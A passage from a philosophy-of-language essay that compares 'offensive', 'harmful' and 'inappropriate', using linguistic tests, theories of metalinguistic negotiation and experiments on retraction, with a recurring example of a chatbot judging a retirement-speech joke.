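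On Solt's account, "tasty" and "beautiful" have no such limits because they describe somebody's response. A dish's texture may be a reason for finding it tasty, but it isn't part of tastiness in the way that a stain is part of dirtiness. Solt points out that "In what way?" is a natural question after someone calls one shirt dirtier than another, whereas "What makes you say that?" suits a claim that the chili is tastier. Participants treated "more intelligent" as purely a matter of opinion, which fits this account poorly because "intelligent" seems to combine several abilities, much as "dirty" combines kinds of dirt.

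"More harmful than" probably belongs in the mixed group. The nearest evidence is Solt's slides for an earlier talk, *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales* (2015), which list "safe" and "dangerous" with the mixed adjectives, though Solt had not tested them. A post that persuades people to drink bleach is more harmful, on any sensible weighting, than one that spoils the end of a film. It is harder to rank a post that slightly frightens a thousand people against one that terrifies one person.

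Whether one thing is "more offensive than" another is probably more a matter of opinion, since the phrase often concerns how somebody responds. But adding an insult about the colleague's late husband would surely make the retirement joke more offensive, and a user who denied that would seem to be mistaken. If most people agree, "offensive" is not quite like "tasty", though Solt's experiment did not test such a case.

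### "I find it offensive" and "I find it harmful"

Another test uses the verb "find". Kennedy accepts "Anna finds tripe tasty" but not "Anna finds tripe vegetarian", while "consider" works with either adjective. "Tall" falls in between. If a basketball team needs a tall player, Anna can say that she doesn't *consider* Carla tall, but "I don't *find* Carla tall" sounds strange. Kennedy concludes that "find" requires subjectivity of assessment, and that a disputed threshold isn't enough. Similarly, someone who *finds* one cake heavier than another must be describing what they were like to eat, while someone who *thinks* one is heavier may have weighed them.

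"Offensive" passes this test. McNally and Stojanovic accept it in sentences like "I find this situation more offensive than the last one". They also accept "The situation was offensive to us" and connect it with the verb "offend", since a situation that was offensive to us is one that offended us. Such sentences require someone to have the experience of being offended.

"I find the joke harmful" sounds odder, and most people would probably say "I think it's harmful". It sounds better when the speaker is describing effects on herself. For example, a novelist who stops writing after every bad review might say she finds criticism harmful. "Useful" and "helpful" may work the same way, and McNally and Stojanovic found both among the most frequent adjectives after "find" in a large collection of British English. "I find it inappropriate" sounds normal, even from someone who has only heard about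 the joke.

The test is too rough to rely on by itself. In a pilot study reported in the 2015 slides, Solt had 24 people rate comparisons such as "I find x tastier than y" on a seven-point scale, where lower numbers meant more acceptable sentences. "Tasty" averaged 1.79 and "tall" 2.54, so people did not reject the sentences with "tall" as firmly as the theory would suggest. McNally and Stojanovic also accept "I find him tall" in some contexts.

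Asking "to whom?" separates the words better, because something is offensive to the people who mind it but harmful to the people it hurts. Fumes can be harmful to Ben even if he never knows about them, but it is odd to say that a joke was offensive to him if he never heard it, unless this means that he *would* have minded. However, someone who means that the joke warrants offence may have no particular person in mind, and can reasonably refuse to name one.

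Another test is whether it makes sense to ask "How do you know?" Almagro and Villanueva (2021), in *Exactly, what do you mean*, discuss the idea that this question suits "The show lasts an hour and a half" but not "I've just watched the show and it's amazing". It is an obvious question for someone who calls a post harmful, while someone who calls a joke offensive is more likely to be asked "Says who?" Almagro and Villanueva warn that the test has exceptions, because friends do ask each other to justify preferring one Beatles album to another.

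A word can pass these tests without having a relativist meaning. Kennedy gives "tasty" a contextualist meaning and argues that faultless disagreement may have more than one source. Showing that people disagree faultlessly about "offensive" therefore wouldn't settle the dispute between contextualists and relativists.

### "Inappropriate for a funeral"

People who call a joke offensive often mean that it was wrong to tell it, so moral words may be a better guide to its meaning than words for food. In *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017) rely on their own judgments of example sentences to conclude that words such as "ethical", "cruel" and "despicable" combine several dimensions and, like "tall", have a threshold somewhere along a scale. An act can be ethical even if it could have been more ethical, whereas a strictly full glass could not be fuller.

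Moral words differ from "tall" in how they combine with phrases such as "for a five-year-old". A child can be tall for a five-year-old without being tall for a basketball player, because the phrase changes the threshold. But it sounds odd to say that an act was "not despicable for a vile person". Faroldi and Soria Ruiz suggest that the threshold for "despicable" depends on the moral values of the person considering the act, not on the acts they compare it with. They cite similar observations about aesthetic words. Calling a hotel "elegant for a Best Western", for instance, suggests that it isn't really elegant.

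"Offensive" may behave in the same way. "It's not offensive for a comedy night" seems to imply that the joke would be offensive almost anywhere else. If so, a model that answers "no" for a specific context should word its answer carefully, since the user may hear an unintended criticism.

"Inappropriate for a funeral" names the occasion that the joke doesn't suit, rather than comparing the joke with others told at funerals. It can also be an audience, as in "inappropriate for children", or a role, as in "inappropriate for a manager to say". Without knowing the occasion, audience or role, it is hard to tell what someone who calls a joke inappropriate objects to. A context-fixed answer therefore suits this word particularly well. A user who replies "not to me" doesn't address the objection, though he can still argue that the model is wrong about what people expect at funerals or that their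 expectations are silly.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz also notice that "perfectly ethical" means ethical in every respect, while "slightly unethical" means unethical in some respect. Similarly, one illness can make a person sick, but being healthy requires everything relevant to be in order. We can say "slightly offensive", "slightly harmful" and "slightly inappropriate", as well as "perfectly harmless" and "perfectly appropriate", but "slightly harmless" sounds odd. If these words follow the same pattern, one serious fault may be enough to make the joke offensive, and a user who denies that it is offensive has to defend it in every respect. Telling the model that he wrote the joke with affection would address only one of those respects.

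A model also needs to be careful when comparing two drafts, because a user who reads that draft A is "more offensive" may conclude that draft B is offensive too. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz similarly observe that calling one act "more despicable" than another suggests that both are despicable, though a speaker can cancel the suggestion.

### What evidence can refute

"Harmful" usually makes a claim about causes. If a model calls a recipe harmful because it contains a poisonous mushroom, and the user shows that the mushroom is edible, the model was wrong by anybody's standard. Calling words harmful is also a claim about effects, though the effects of words are harder to trace. *Sticks and Stones* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies people's belief that words can harm. Two people who differ in that belief could disagree about whether a joke is harmful even if they agree about everything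 in the joke.

Something can also offend people without harming them. Feinberg's reason was that people have no interest in avoiding offence as such. *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms* argues that a dismissive remark that might do no harm on its own can be harmful after years of dismissive treatment. Whether the retirement joke harms the colleague might then depend on how many jokes about her age she has already put up with, which the user could find out.

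Evidence can't settle what should count as harm. If distress counts, "harmful" has many of the same difficulties as "offensive", because whether something is harmful then depends on how the target reacts. *Should We Protect Animals from Hate Speech?* raises the problem of people who are not wounded by what seems to be hate speech against them. An attack on an unusually resilient person would be harmless if distress were the only harm that mattered.

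People's judgments of harm also seem to reflect more than consequences. *Expression at the edge* reports an experiment in which students' belief that a professor's statement would cause physical or psychological harm varied with the group it targeted. The students may have had a good reason, since some groups may be more vulnerable than others. But in *Ordinary citizens are more severe towards verbal than nonverbal hate-motivated incidents*, participants rated verbal attacks as more harmful to the victim than nonverbal attacks with identical consequences. That result is harder to explain by a difference in consequences, unless participants imagined some that the researchers had not described. Some people may call an attack harmful partly to condemn it.

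### When a plain statement gives offence

Almagro and Villanueva begin with an example from the poet Claudia Rankine, in which a friend says "you are always on sabbatical" to someone who has the same sabbatical schedule as everyone else. The sentence contains no insulting word, but it sounds different once we know that the friend is white and the listener is not.

With their colleague Hannikainen, they tested how such facts affect people's judgments. Each participant read eight short stories in which someone makes a seemingly descriptive remark. The researchers randomly varied the speaker's status and intention, and whether the remark harmed the audience. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the speaker "simply offers information" and that the speaker "is being offensive", and said whether people should say that kind of thing. All three factors had an effect, and status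 had the largest. A second study separated the speaker's social status from group membership, and membership appeared to matter more.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants how much each factor mattered in general. Participants rated intention highest and the speaker's identity lowest, the reverse of what their answers to the stories implied. Almagro and Villanueva conclude that people often don't know what drives their own judgments. That may be right, but some participants may have been saying what *ought* to matter, and others may have guessed the speaker's intention from the speaker's identity. The size of each effect also depends on how sharply the stories varied that factor.

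In an experiment on social media posts, *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* found that some features of a post's content strongly affected how hateful people judged it, while its context made little difference. Context may matter most when the wording is ambiguous. *COBRA Frames* gives the example "your English is very good", which may be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague but a sincere compliment from a language teacher to a student. A model given only the sentence can't determine which it is.

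A true statement can still be offensive, so "But it's true" is a weak defence against a charge of offensiveness. Almagro and Villanueva describe a 2008 article in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which estimated that an obese population would consume 18 percent more food energy than one of normal weight, and connected this with food prices. A critic replied that the argument blamed people who were already marginalised. The critic could be right about the blame even if the estimate was correct. Whether the article made readers think worse of fat people is a separate question that a study of readers could answer.

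The wording of a verdict can also make it sound more or less like a fact. *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* found that people rated a text as more subjective when an adjective such as "frustrating" appeared in the part of a sentence that normally gives new information than when it appeared in the part that repeats something already known. An AI system that says "the joke is offensive" is openly giving a verdict, but one that says "you could replace the offensive joke with a story" is treating the verdict as settled. A user who disagrees may have more reason to object to the second wording.

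### The same joke under three words

The user could have asked the model whether his joke was offensive, inappropriate or harmful. The table shows how his choice of word would affect the argument that follows.

| Word | A fact that could change the verdict | What could remain in dispute | Evidence about the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | The colleague wrote the joke herself. | Whether a joke about age gives anyone good reason to mind | Linguists have judged example sentences, and Almagro and Villanueva tested when people call a speaker offensive. Nobody in Solt's experiment judged "more offensive than". |
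| Inappropriate | The office always teases people who retire. | Whether the office's custom deserves respect | Inferred from phrases such as "for a funeral" and from moral adjectives |
| Harmful | Younger colleagues have been using jokes like this to push her out. | Whether one unhappy evening counts as harm | Experiments have tested judgments of harm. The claim about "more harmful than" is inferred from words such as "dirty". |

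User-relative answers are easiest to defend for "offensive", at least when the user wants to know whether *he* would mind the joke, and hardest to defend for "harmful". If the model has good evidence that a joke will damage the colleague's standing at work, the user's more relaxed standard may affect whether that damage deserves the word "harmful", but it doesn't make the damage any less likely.

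## Can the dispute be about where to set the standard?

The user may accept the model's whole account of how his joke could affect the colleague and still refuse to call it offensive. If both are trying to describe the same fact, it is hard to see how the discussion could continue. Several philosophers and linguists think that people in this position are often settling how to apply the word rather than describing a fact.

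### Two cooks and a pot of chili

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, tasting the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about what it tastes like. But their kitchen has no settled threshold for how hot a chili must be to count as spicy, so each adopts one and says something true by it. They still disagree, because Oscar also conveys that they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie conveys that they shouldn't. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word to argue for how it should be used.

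Cooks have a practical reason to care whether a dish counts as "spicy," because people tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen agrees that it does. Plunkett and Sundell think the same thing happens when people argue about what counts as "cold" in a shared office or "rich" for tax purposes.

Contextualists can use this idea to answer the objection that their theory makes disagreement disappear. In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell say they don't need to prove that this analysis is correct for any particular dispute. They only want to show that genuine disagreement is not enough evidence that two people mean the same thing by a word.

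Some disputes about a word's threshold are about what the existing standard is, and aren't negotiations over what it should be. Plunkett and Sundell borrow an example from the linguist Chris Barker, in which a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. Someone answers that Feynman, another guest, is tall. The visitor can already see how tall Feynman is, so the answer tells them only that the local threshold is no higher than that. If another local says, "No, Feynman isn't tall," the two locals disagree about an existing standard and one of them is presumably wrong, whereas Oscar and Callie have no existing standard to be wrong about.

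*Negotiating Taste* (Barker, 2013) extends this approach to "tasty". On Barker's view, calling a dish tasty narrows down a vague standard. The speaker may be moving borderline cases to one side of the line or telling others where the line already is.

The model's "yes" about the retirement joke could be a report of an existing standard or a proposal for a new one. If the office has a settled custom against jokes about age, the "yes" may be a report of that custom, and the user can check whether it is accurate. If nobody has ever told such a joke there, the "yes" is closer to a proposal that jokes like this one should count as offensive at the party. The user has less reason to defer to a proposal than to an accurate report, but he can't tell from the "yes" alone which one he is getting.

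### Standards that people take for granted

Silk agrees that people use moral language to influence which standard others accept, and tries to explain how they can do this without mentioning standards. When someone acts in a way that makes sense only under a certain assumption, other people can tell what that person is assuming. If the others carry on as though the assumption were correct, it becomes shared.

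In Silk's example, Amanda and Billy are playing with three children. The two white children are laughing, and Nick, who is not white, is bored. Amanda, whom Billy knows to be racist, says, "Look, the children are laughing!" Her remark is true only if "the children" excludes Nick. Billy could ask why she is ignoring Nick, but he can also just say, "No, the children aren't laughing." If he lets the remark pass, he has gone along with leaving Nick out, which may make it easier for her to do so again.

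The same can happen in a chat. If the model calls the joke offensive and the user asks for another one, the rest of the conversation will probably proceed as if jokes about age were ruled out. The user can prevent this by saying "It isn't," even without giving a reason. So a bare denial may be a refusal to accept the model's standard rather than a failed argument.

Silk tries to explain why this is routine with moral words but not with "I" by appealing to factors such as the question under discussion and the speakers' goals. This approach seems promising for the joke, because a user who already knows the wording and the guest list is mainly asking how to judge them. Silk leaves open whether it will succeed in general.

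Not every such dispute is about a threshold. Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives* describes two friends choosing a birthday cake. If one calls a cake tasty and the other says it isn't and they can find a better one, they may disagree only about how tasty a cake must be for the occasion. But if the other calls it gross, lowering the threshold a little won't resolve the disagreement.

Similarly, a user who says "It's only a mild dig" is arguing about the threshold, while one who says "It isn't a dig at all, it's affectionate" is arguing about how offensive the joke is. If the model responds to the second user by explaining that retirement parties call for extra care, it is defending the threshold, which he didn't dispute.

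### Clashing attitudes and blocked commitments

Expressivists think the conflict is between people's attitudes and that disputes about words are at most a symptom of it. In *Value in Language* (2021), a collection edited by Zeman, the philosopher Natalia Karczewska describes two ways in which attitudes can clash. In the first, no single person could hold both attitudes at once, as with liking and disliking the taste of sprouts. In the second, the attitudes can't both be satisfied, as when two people each want the last piece of cake.

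The first kind of clash doesn't seem to be enough for a dispute because, as MacFarlane observed, "You're wrong" is an odd reply to someone who merely reports a liking. According to Karczewska, Teresa Marques and Manuel García-Carpintero therefore suggest that each speaker wants both of them to have the same desires. The colleague would then want the user to share her disapproval of the joke, and he would want her to stop disapproving, so they couldn't both get what they want.

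Karczewska doubts that attitudes explain the disagreement, because people can disagree without having the attitudes their words suggest. Suppose Amy hates sprouts but tells a nice farmer they are tasty, and Betty says bluntly that they aren't. If Betty hates sprouts too, her attitude doesn't clash with Amy's, yet it still makes sense for her to contradict Amy.

Karczewska's own explanation is that people who call something tasty are usually praising it as well as stating their taste. By praising the sprouts, Amy tries to establish commitments that she and Betty will share, such as a plan to have sprouts for dinner. Betty's "no" prevents those commitments from taking effect. The commitments matter more with moral words. If Amy says that Chris behaved well and Betty accepts this, they can expect each other to praise people who act in the same way.

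This account is easier to apply to a chatbot than one based on attitudes, because it doesn't require deciding whether the model disapproves of anything. If the user accepts its "yes", he can reasonably expect it not to suggest another joke of the same kind. It is less clear what he has committed himself to. If he promised the colleague to drop the joke and then told it anyway, he would have let her down, but few people would think he had let the chatbot down by breaking the same promise to it. The commitments that matter to him are mostly to the people at the party, who aren't in the conversation.

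### "I'm talking about the joke, not the word"

If someone told the user that he and the model were negotiating over the word "offensive", he would probably protest that he was talking about his joke. Karczewska thinks such protests are a problem for the metalinguistic account. She argues that if the account were correct, the impression of disagreement should vanish once someone explained to the speakers what they were doing. But some people would reject that explanation even after thinking about it.

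Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers know they disagree, and roughly what is at stake, but can't reliably tell whether the conflict is in what they literally said or in what they conveyed. Linguists themselves disagree about where that boundary is. People may also still care about a dispute after learning that it concerns a word. In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows a United Nations definition that covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or obtain information. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition, which requires pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. They could drop the word "torture" and describe exactly what interrogators do to prisoners. But neither is likely to give the word up, because so much moral and legal condemnation depends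 on it.

"Offensive" carries some condemnation too. If the user offers to cut the joke because "it doesn't quite suit the occasion", the colleague may not be satisfied. She may want him to admit that it was offensive, because that would mean criticizing the joke and perhaps himself for writing it.

The reply makes the metalinguistic account harder to test. If speakers' own descriptions of their disputes are such weak evidence, critics need another way to show that a particular dispute is *not* a negotiation over a word. Plunkett and Sundell think such negotiations are very common, though they don't claim that every dispute about values is one.

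A different objection is that people can agree about a word without resolving their real dispute. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. Suppose the user and the colleague agree to call a joke offensive whenever it mocks someone's age, which makes his joke offensive. He can still say that some offensive jokes are fine to tell, and she can still reply that this one isn't, so they would be having much the same argument about the word "fine".

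Plunkett and Sundell's partial answer is to distinguish what a dispute is about from why people have it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car, but the argument is still about Subarus. Likewise, the user and the colleague may argue about "offensive" because they disagree about how to treat older people at work, so this disagreement can outlast the argument about the word. This seems right, but it means that negotiating over the word is only part of what they are doing. If the argument moves on to "fine" and then to "right" and "good", it reaches the words that Plunkett and Sundell consider hardest to analyze in their way.

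In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about values are metalinguistic but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell reverse the direction of justification. On their account, speakers work out the best use of a word from the social role it already has. The retirement joke shows why this might seem backwards. Suppose the organisers called the joke offensive only because they knew the word gets things cut from speeches. The colleague could fairly complain that their reason for cutting it should be that something is wrong with it, which is what "offensive" is supposed to mean.

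### What people need the answer for

The philosopher Alex Davies, also writing in *Value in Language*, argues that whether faultless disagreement is possible depends on the speakers' reasons for making a judgment. Most writers on the subject assume instead that certain words, such as "tasty" and "funny", make it possible. Some reasons for making a judgment favour a particular criterion, just as driving to Watford gives you a reason to turn a particular way at a junction. Davies calls a reason *permissive* if it allows two criteria that give opposite answers about the same case.

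His main example uses "rich", which doesn't usually appear on lists of subjective words. Mary has won a million dollars in a lottery. Didi says that she is rich, and Naomi, in a separate conversation, says that she isn't. Davies varies why each of them is judging:

| Didi's reason | Naomi's reason | Do they disagree? | Is anyone mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle talk about whether the rich deserve their money | The same | Yes | No |
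| Idle talk about whether the rich deserve their money | A friend is curious to meet someone rich | Yes | No |
| To find someone who could replace a family's stolen Christmas presents | The same | Yes | Naomi |
| To find someone who could replace a family's stolen Christmas presents | To find a buyer for a 98-million-dollar apartment | No | No |
| Idle talk about whether the rich deserve their money | To find a buyer for a 98-million-dollar apartment | No | No |

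In these examples, the disagreement is faultless only when both reasons are permissive. Davies finds the same pattern with "funny". Maksim and Nikolai, scouts for different comedy clubs, watch the same comedian. Maksim tells his boss that she isn't funny, because a sample of his club's audience didn't enjoy the act. Nikolai tells his boss, whose customers have a different sense of humour, that she is. Neither scout is mistaken, and they don't disagree. Later their friends ask how the act was, just to make conversation, and each scout gives his personal opinion. Maksim says she was funny and Nikolai says she wasn't. This time they disagree, but neither is mistaken.

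One objection comes from experiments such as Solt's, in which people classified disagreements very differently depending on the adjective. Davies replies that people who see a sentence without context imagine a typical context, which may differ from word to word. Researchers could test this by telling participants why each speaker wants to know. For now, the entries in the table are based on Davies's own sense of the examples.

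Davies also uses the distinction to criticise Barker and Sundell. Sundell explains why people bother to negotiate over a word by pointing to cases where something important depends on it. Davies argues that in those cases the speakers' purpose has already fixed the standard, so they can only discover what it is, and if they disagree, one of them is wrong. Faultless disagreements arise when little depends on the answer, and people argue for other reasons, such as enjoying an argument or showing what sort of person they are.

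This may underestimate how much a purpose can leave open. The user wants to give the colleague a pleasant send-off, which rules out a joke that would humiliate her but may not settle whether a mild joke that she would half enjoy is acceptable. By Davies's own definition, the user's reason would be permissive about the mild joke, even though quite a lot depends on the answer. The user and the model could then disagree faultlessly and still have good reason to negotiate.

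### One speech, one rule

How much the user's "it isn't" matters therefore depends on why he asked. If he asked because he has to give the speech on Friday, and the joke would humiliate the colleague, his general view that jokes about age never offend doesn't help him. If he had read the joke in a book and was just curious, he and the model could disagree without either being wrong.

Suppose, though, that he mainly wants the speech to get laughs, while the colleague wants a dignified farewell. They might then be like the two scouts, with "it isn't offensive" true for his purpose and "it is" true for hers. But each comedy club can book its own acts, whereas the party will have only one speech. Even if their claims don't conflict, the user and the colleague still have to settle whether the joke goes in.

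If the shared office has one thermostat, everyone has to live with the same setting, so it helps to agree on what counts as cold. They wouldn't need to agree if each person had a heater under the desk. An online forum is like the office with one thermostat, because its moderators must either leave a post up for all the members or remove it for all of them. Members also want to know in advance what the moderators will remove. If a model advised each moderator by that moderator's own standard, one might remove a post on Monday and another might approve an identical one on Tuesday.

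A group can agree on a rule without agreeing on what "offensive" means. The user can cut the joke and still think it was inoffensive, and a forum can ban jokes about age without asking its members to agree that they are offensive. When a group needs a decision, a model can often help by proposing the rule openly. It might say, "I'd leave jokes about her age out of a speech that the whole office will hear." The user can then object that the office is used to such jokes, or that she has asked for a proper roast, without first arguing about the word.

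An open proposal also makes it easier to see who should decide. The model won't be at the party, and it may be making the same proposal to many other users. The organisers and the colleague have a better claim than the model to set the rule, as do a forum's members or moderators for their forum.

Sometimes nobody needs a shared rule. Suppose a man plans to watch a comedy special alone and wants to know beforehand whether he would find it offensive. Judging it by his office's standard would be useless to him. Nobody else has to accept his own standard, though someone might still think it's a bad one.

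## Do people take back or reject verdicts when standards change?

Relativists and contextualists disagree about whether the model must take back its old "yes" if the office comes to enjoy jokes about age. Both sides say that ordinary speakers agree with them, so researchers have asked such speakers about similar cases. The experiments mostly use words such as "tasty" and "fun", or sentences with "might". None set out to test "offensive" or "harmful", so they apply to the joke only by analogy.

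### A wrong guess about Boston

Whether Joe "might be in Boston" depends on someone's information, much as whether fish sticks are tasty depends on someone's taste. The two theories therefore differ on "might" too, and relativists expect a speaker who said Joe might be in Boston to take it back after learning that he is elsewhere.

People sometimes refuse to take back what they said. Zeman (2024), in *Relativism and Retraction*, discusses an example from von Fintel and Gillies in which Alex, helping Billy look for his keys, says they might be in the drawer. Billy finds the drawer empty and asks why Alex said that. Alex protests that he only said they *might* be there, and that they might have been. He sounds a little stubborn, but he hasn't misused "might".

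Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin tested a similar case in *Epistemic Modals and Context* (2014). In their story, as Kneer describes it, Sally considers everything she knows and says, "Joe might be in Boston." George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley, and tells her so. On a scale from 1 to 7, some participants rated how far they agreed that what Sally said was false, and others rated how far they agreed that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. In a control version, Sally says that Joe *is* in Boston.

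Almagro, Bordonaba-Plou and Villanueva (2023), in *Retraction in public settings*, asked people whether Sally's claim was false and whether she could appropriately take it back. For the control version, agreement averaged about 6 on both questions. For the "might" version, it averaged only about 3 on the first question but about 5.5 on the second, so people generally thought it fine for Sally to retract a claim they did not consider false.

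Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a speaker who retracts may just be signalling that she no longer wants the conversation to build on her earlier remark. Sally's "might" kept Boston open as a possibility, and after the email there was no point in keeping it open. Justin Khoo found a similar gap in 2015 when he asked about rejecting someone else's claim. His participants were willing to reject an expert's "might" claim about whether a gangster was dead, but their agreement that it was false averaged only 2.42. This fits the contextualists' point that "no" can reject something other than the claim itself.

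### Fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, based an experiment on MacFarlane's childhood memory of fish sticks. Five-year-old John tells his sister Sally that fish sticks are delicious. Twenty years later she asks whether he still likes them, and he says he doesn't. Some participants read that Sally calls his old remark false, and others read that she says he is "required to take back" what he said. They rated their agreement with her from 1 to 7. MacFarlane's relativism predicts high ratings for both statements, and contextualism predicts low ones.

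In a second story, John changes his mind about whether building sandcastles is fun. Because a duty to retract might fade over twenty years, Kneer added a third story in which Ben calls salmon delicious but stops liking it within weeks. The last of the three experiments repeated all the stories alongside two comparison versions, one in which the speaker likes the thing throughout and one in which he never liked it but praised it anyway. Kneer recruited 747 people online and kept 548, after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers.

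| Story | Agreement that the old claim was false | Agreement that the speaker must take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fish sticks, liked and then disliked | 2.24 | 2.77 |
| Sandcastles, fun and then not | 2.21 | 2.34 |
| Salmon, liked and then disliked | 2.41 | 2.51 |
| All three repeated, taste changes | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| All three, liked throughout | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| All three, never liked | 5.96 | 4.25 |

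These results seem to count against MacFarlane's view. Participants disagreed with both statements when tastes changed, and the shorter delay in the salmon story made no real difference.

The last row shows a stranger result. Participants agreed with contextualists and relativists that the claim was false if the speaker never liked the food, yet on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that he had to take it back. Kneer concludes that there is probably no rule requiring people to retract false claims. But participants may also have heard "required" as a stronger word than MacFarlane meant, which would make Sally's demand seem severe for an insincere compliment about fish sticks that the speaker gave at age five.

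### What "required to retract" measures

In a 2022 follow-up, Kneer gave the Boston story to 159 people and varied only one word in the question. Agreement averaged 5.75 when the question was whether it would be *appropriate* for Sally to take back her "might" claim, and 3.41 when it was whether she was *required* to. Kneer argues that only the "required" question tests MacFarlane's rule, because many things, such as speaking clearly, are appropriate in conversation without being part of what a claim commits a speaker to.

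In a 2024 study, Teresa Marques found much the same among Spanish speakers. In her version of the story, which Zeman describes in *Disagreement, Retraction, and the Importance of Perspective*, Joe is in Valencia and Sara says he might be in Barcelona. Participants tended to think that Sara could appropriately withdraw the claim but was not obliged to. Kneer, citing the study before its publication, gives an average of 2.9 for the obligation.

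Another worry is that "required" and "permissible" are partly technical terms. Philosophers who apply them to assertion mean what the rules of language demand, but participants may be thinking about manners or morals. Dinges and Zakkou (2020) raise this problem in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*. Kneer replies that it is hard to see how morality or etiquette could interfere with judgments about bubblegum and fish sticks. But a participant might think it unwise to hold a grown man to what he said at five, and that judgment, which is about reasonableness rather than the rules of language, could lower the ratings.

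Kneer also argues from research on when people may make a claim. In a study of more than 1,000 speakers in the United States, Germany and Japan, people thought that someone with good evidence should make a claim even if it turned out to be false. Kneer thinks it would be odd if the standard for keeping a claim were stricter than the standard for making it. This argument seems weaker than the experiments, because a speaker can be blameless for making a claim and still have to take it back, as with the news of Uncle Jack's broken leg.

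Zeman thinks relativists should stop claiming that retraction is always mandatory, which would make Knobe and Yalcin's question about whether it is appropriate the important one. He adds that their participants also judged the claim false in about half of the cases where they found retraction appropriate. But each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiment can't show how often the two judgments go together.

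Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, argue that Kneer's results support MacFarlane's account of what taste words mean. On their view, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment to give reasons for it if properly asked, and retracting the claim cancels that commitment. They argue that relativists should tie the commitment to the context in which the person spoke. John could then meet it at twenty-five by pointing out that he loved fish sticks at five, and he would not have to retract. So relativists and nonindexical contextualists should both predict that people will let John stand by his remark, as Kneer's participants did.

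If they are right, the results count mainly against invariantism about taste. Invariantists think that fish sticks either are or aren't delicious, whoever is judging. An invariantist who called them delicious at five and now thinks they aren't should conclude that he was wrong then. But on this defence, retraction no longer distinguishes MacFarlane's theory from nonindexical contextualism. Kneer's participants also disagreed that John's old claim was false, which the defence doesn't explain. The easiest explanation is that the claim was about the tastes John had then, as indexical contextualists think.

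### Changing your mind about bubblegum

Dinges and Zakkou avoided the word "required" by asking people what they would say themselves. Participants imagined trying a bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it and telling a friend that it isn't tasty. A few weeks later they have come to like it, and the friend reminds them of the remark. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to reply "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty," and how likely to reply "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty." Other participants imagined liking the gum first and later coming to dislike it.

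Among the 289 participants, those who had come to like Yumble rated "false" higher than "true" on average, 54 to 38. Those who had stopped liking it rated "true" at 47 and "false" at 43, too close to count as a preference. These averages are near the middle, but a typical participant rated one reply more than 50 points above the other, and participants differed over which one they preferred.

Dinges and Zakkou call the difference between the two groups a direction effect. They found it again among 251 people after replacing "isn't tasty" with "tastes bad", so an aversion to the word "not" doesn't explain it. When the original remark was "I find Yumble tasty" or "I don't find Yumble tasty", another 252 people clearly preferred "true", which suggests they understood the task.

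Their explanation is that "tasty" is ambiguous. It can mean "tasty to me", as contextualists think, or have the meaning that relativists give it. Listeners tend to take an unclear criticism in its harsher sense, so "It wasn't the best talk I ever heard" usually means the talk was bad. "Yumble isn't tasty" is harsher if it invites the friend to agree than if it only reports the speaker's dislike. So people lean towards the relativist reading, and on that reading the old remark is false once the speaker likes the gum.

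"Offensive" is also a criticism. If this explanation applies to it, people who have become more relaxed about jokes should be more willing to call an old "it's offensive" false than people who have become stricter are to call an old "it isn't offensive" false. These experiments didn't test that prediction, and the effect was small even for bubblegum.

Kneer thinks the even split came from bad wording, because the reply "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds confused. The follow-up replaced the second sentence with "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty." Among 239 people, the average likelihood of giving the "true" reply rose above 80, and the average for the unchanged "false" reply fell below 25. When 145 others had to choose, more than three quarters picked "true" and fewer than one in ten picked "false". In a third version, both replies mentioned past and present tastes,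 and the 182 participants again favoured "true".

The new wording may have inflated support for contextualism. It explains the old remark by what the speaker *found* tasty, and Dinges and Zakkou had already shown that people treat "I find it tasty" as contextualists predict. The reply may have led some participants to adopt that reading. This can't explain the fish stick results, though, because there Sally simply called the old remark false, and people disagreed with her.

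Kneer also dismisses the direction effect as small and unstable. It was absent from the first of these experiments, and Kneer says it was reversed in the second. But as Kneer describes the second experiment, people who had stopped liking the gum gave more "true" replies, which seems to be the same direction as the original effect.

### Whose perspective did participants take?

Participants reading about John can judge his old remark by his taste as a boy or his taste as a man. Zeman objects that the experiments do not control which one they use. If they use the boy's taste, they will see nothing to take back. Telling them that John no longer likes fish sticks ensures that they know his taste has changed, but not that they judge by his new taste.

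A contextualist can answer that people judge an old remark by the speaker's old taste because that taste determines whether the remark was true. Zeman replies that a *flexible* relativism predicts the same result. On this version, the person assessing a claim can sometimes adopt the perspective the speaker had when making it, and has to retract only when judging from a different one. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket, explaining that she might win. The next day, after she has lost, a friend asks why she bought it. She can sensibly stand by her remark, because the question is about her reasons at the time.

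Flexible relativism could fit any result if its defenders can wait for the answers and then say which perspective people must have taken, so they need to predict the perspective in advance. In 2018, Bob Beddor and Andy Egan tried to do this for "might" claims by changing the question that participants thought they were answering. Almagro and colleagues report that 85 percent of participants called a claim false when the issue was whether it was true, and 67 percent did when the issue was whether the speaker had inquired properly. In a second experiment, the figures were 59 and 33 percent.

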